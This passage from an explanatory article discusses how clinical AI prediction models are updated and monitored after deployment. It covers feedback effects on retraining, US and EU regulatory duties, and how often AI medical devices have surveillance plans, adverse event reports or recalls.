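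Automatic updating is riskier when predictions affect outcomes. If treatment prevents sepsis in most flagged patients, a model updated on those outcomes could rate similar patients as low risk and stop flagging them. Corbin and colleagues warn that updating a model without allowing for this can do more harm than good. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, add that a model that changes continually is hard to audit and may respond to random fluctuations.

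Levy and colleagues recommend telling staff about every update and having a clinician, a developer or both review the system periodically. For warfarin, the software could calculate new thresholds automatically and a person could approve them before they take effect.

### Legal duties and actual practice

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 can exempt software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations and not have to rely mainly on the software. It might be hard for a warfarin program that uses 100 decision trees to meet that condition.

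For software that does count as a device, a 2022 US law lets the FDA approve a plan for changes before the manufacturer makes them. A threshold reset would suit such a plan, because the manufacturer can specify the reset rule before seeing the new labels. Dolin and colleagues also cite 2017 guidance in which the FDA stresses continued evaluation of medical software in use.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices after sale. Hospitals that make devices for their own patients can be exempt from many of its requirements, but they still have to review experience from clinical use and correct problems.

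Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment, citing an October 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *NPJ Digital Medicine*. The review's title refers to "reporting gaps", so the figure probably reflects what manufacturers disclosed, and some may monitor their products without saying so. A manufacturer may also publish a plan without carrying it out.

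*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined AI devices cleared up to July 2023. It found that 5.2% had reports of adverse events after sale and 5.8% had been recalled. These low figures are weak evidence of safety, because a hospital that doesn't compare predictions with outcomes will find few errors to report.
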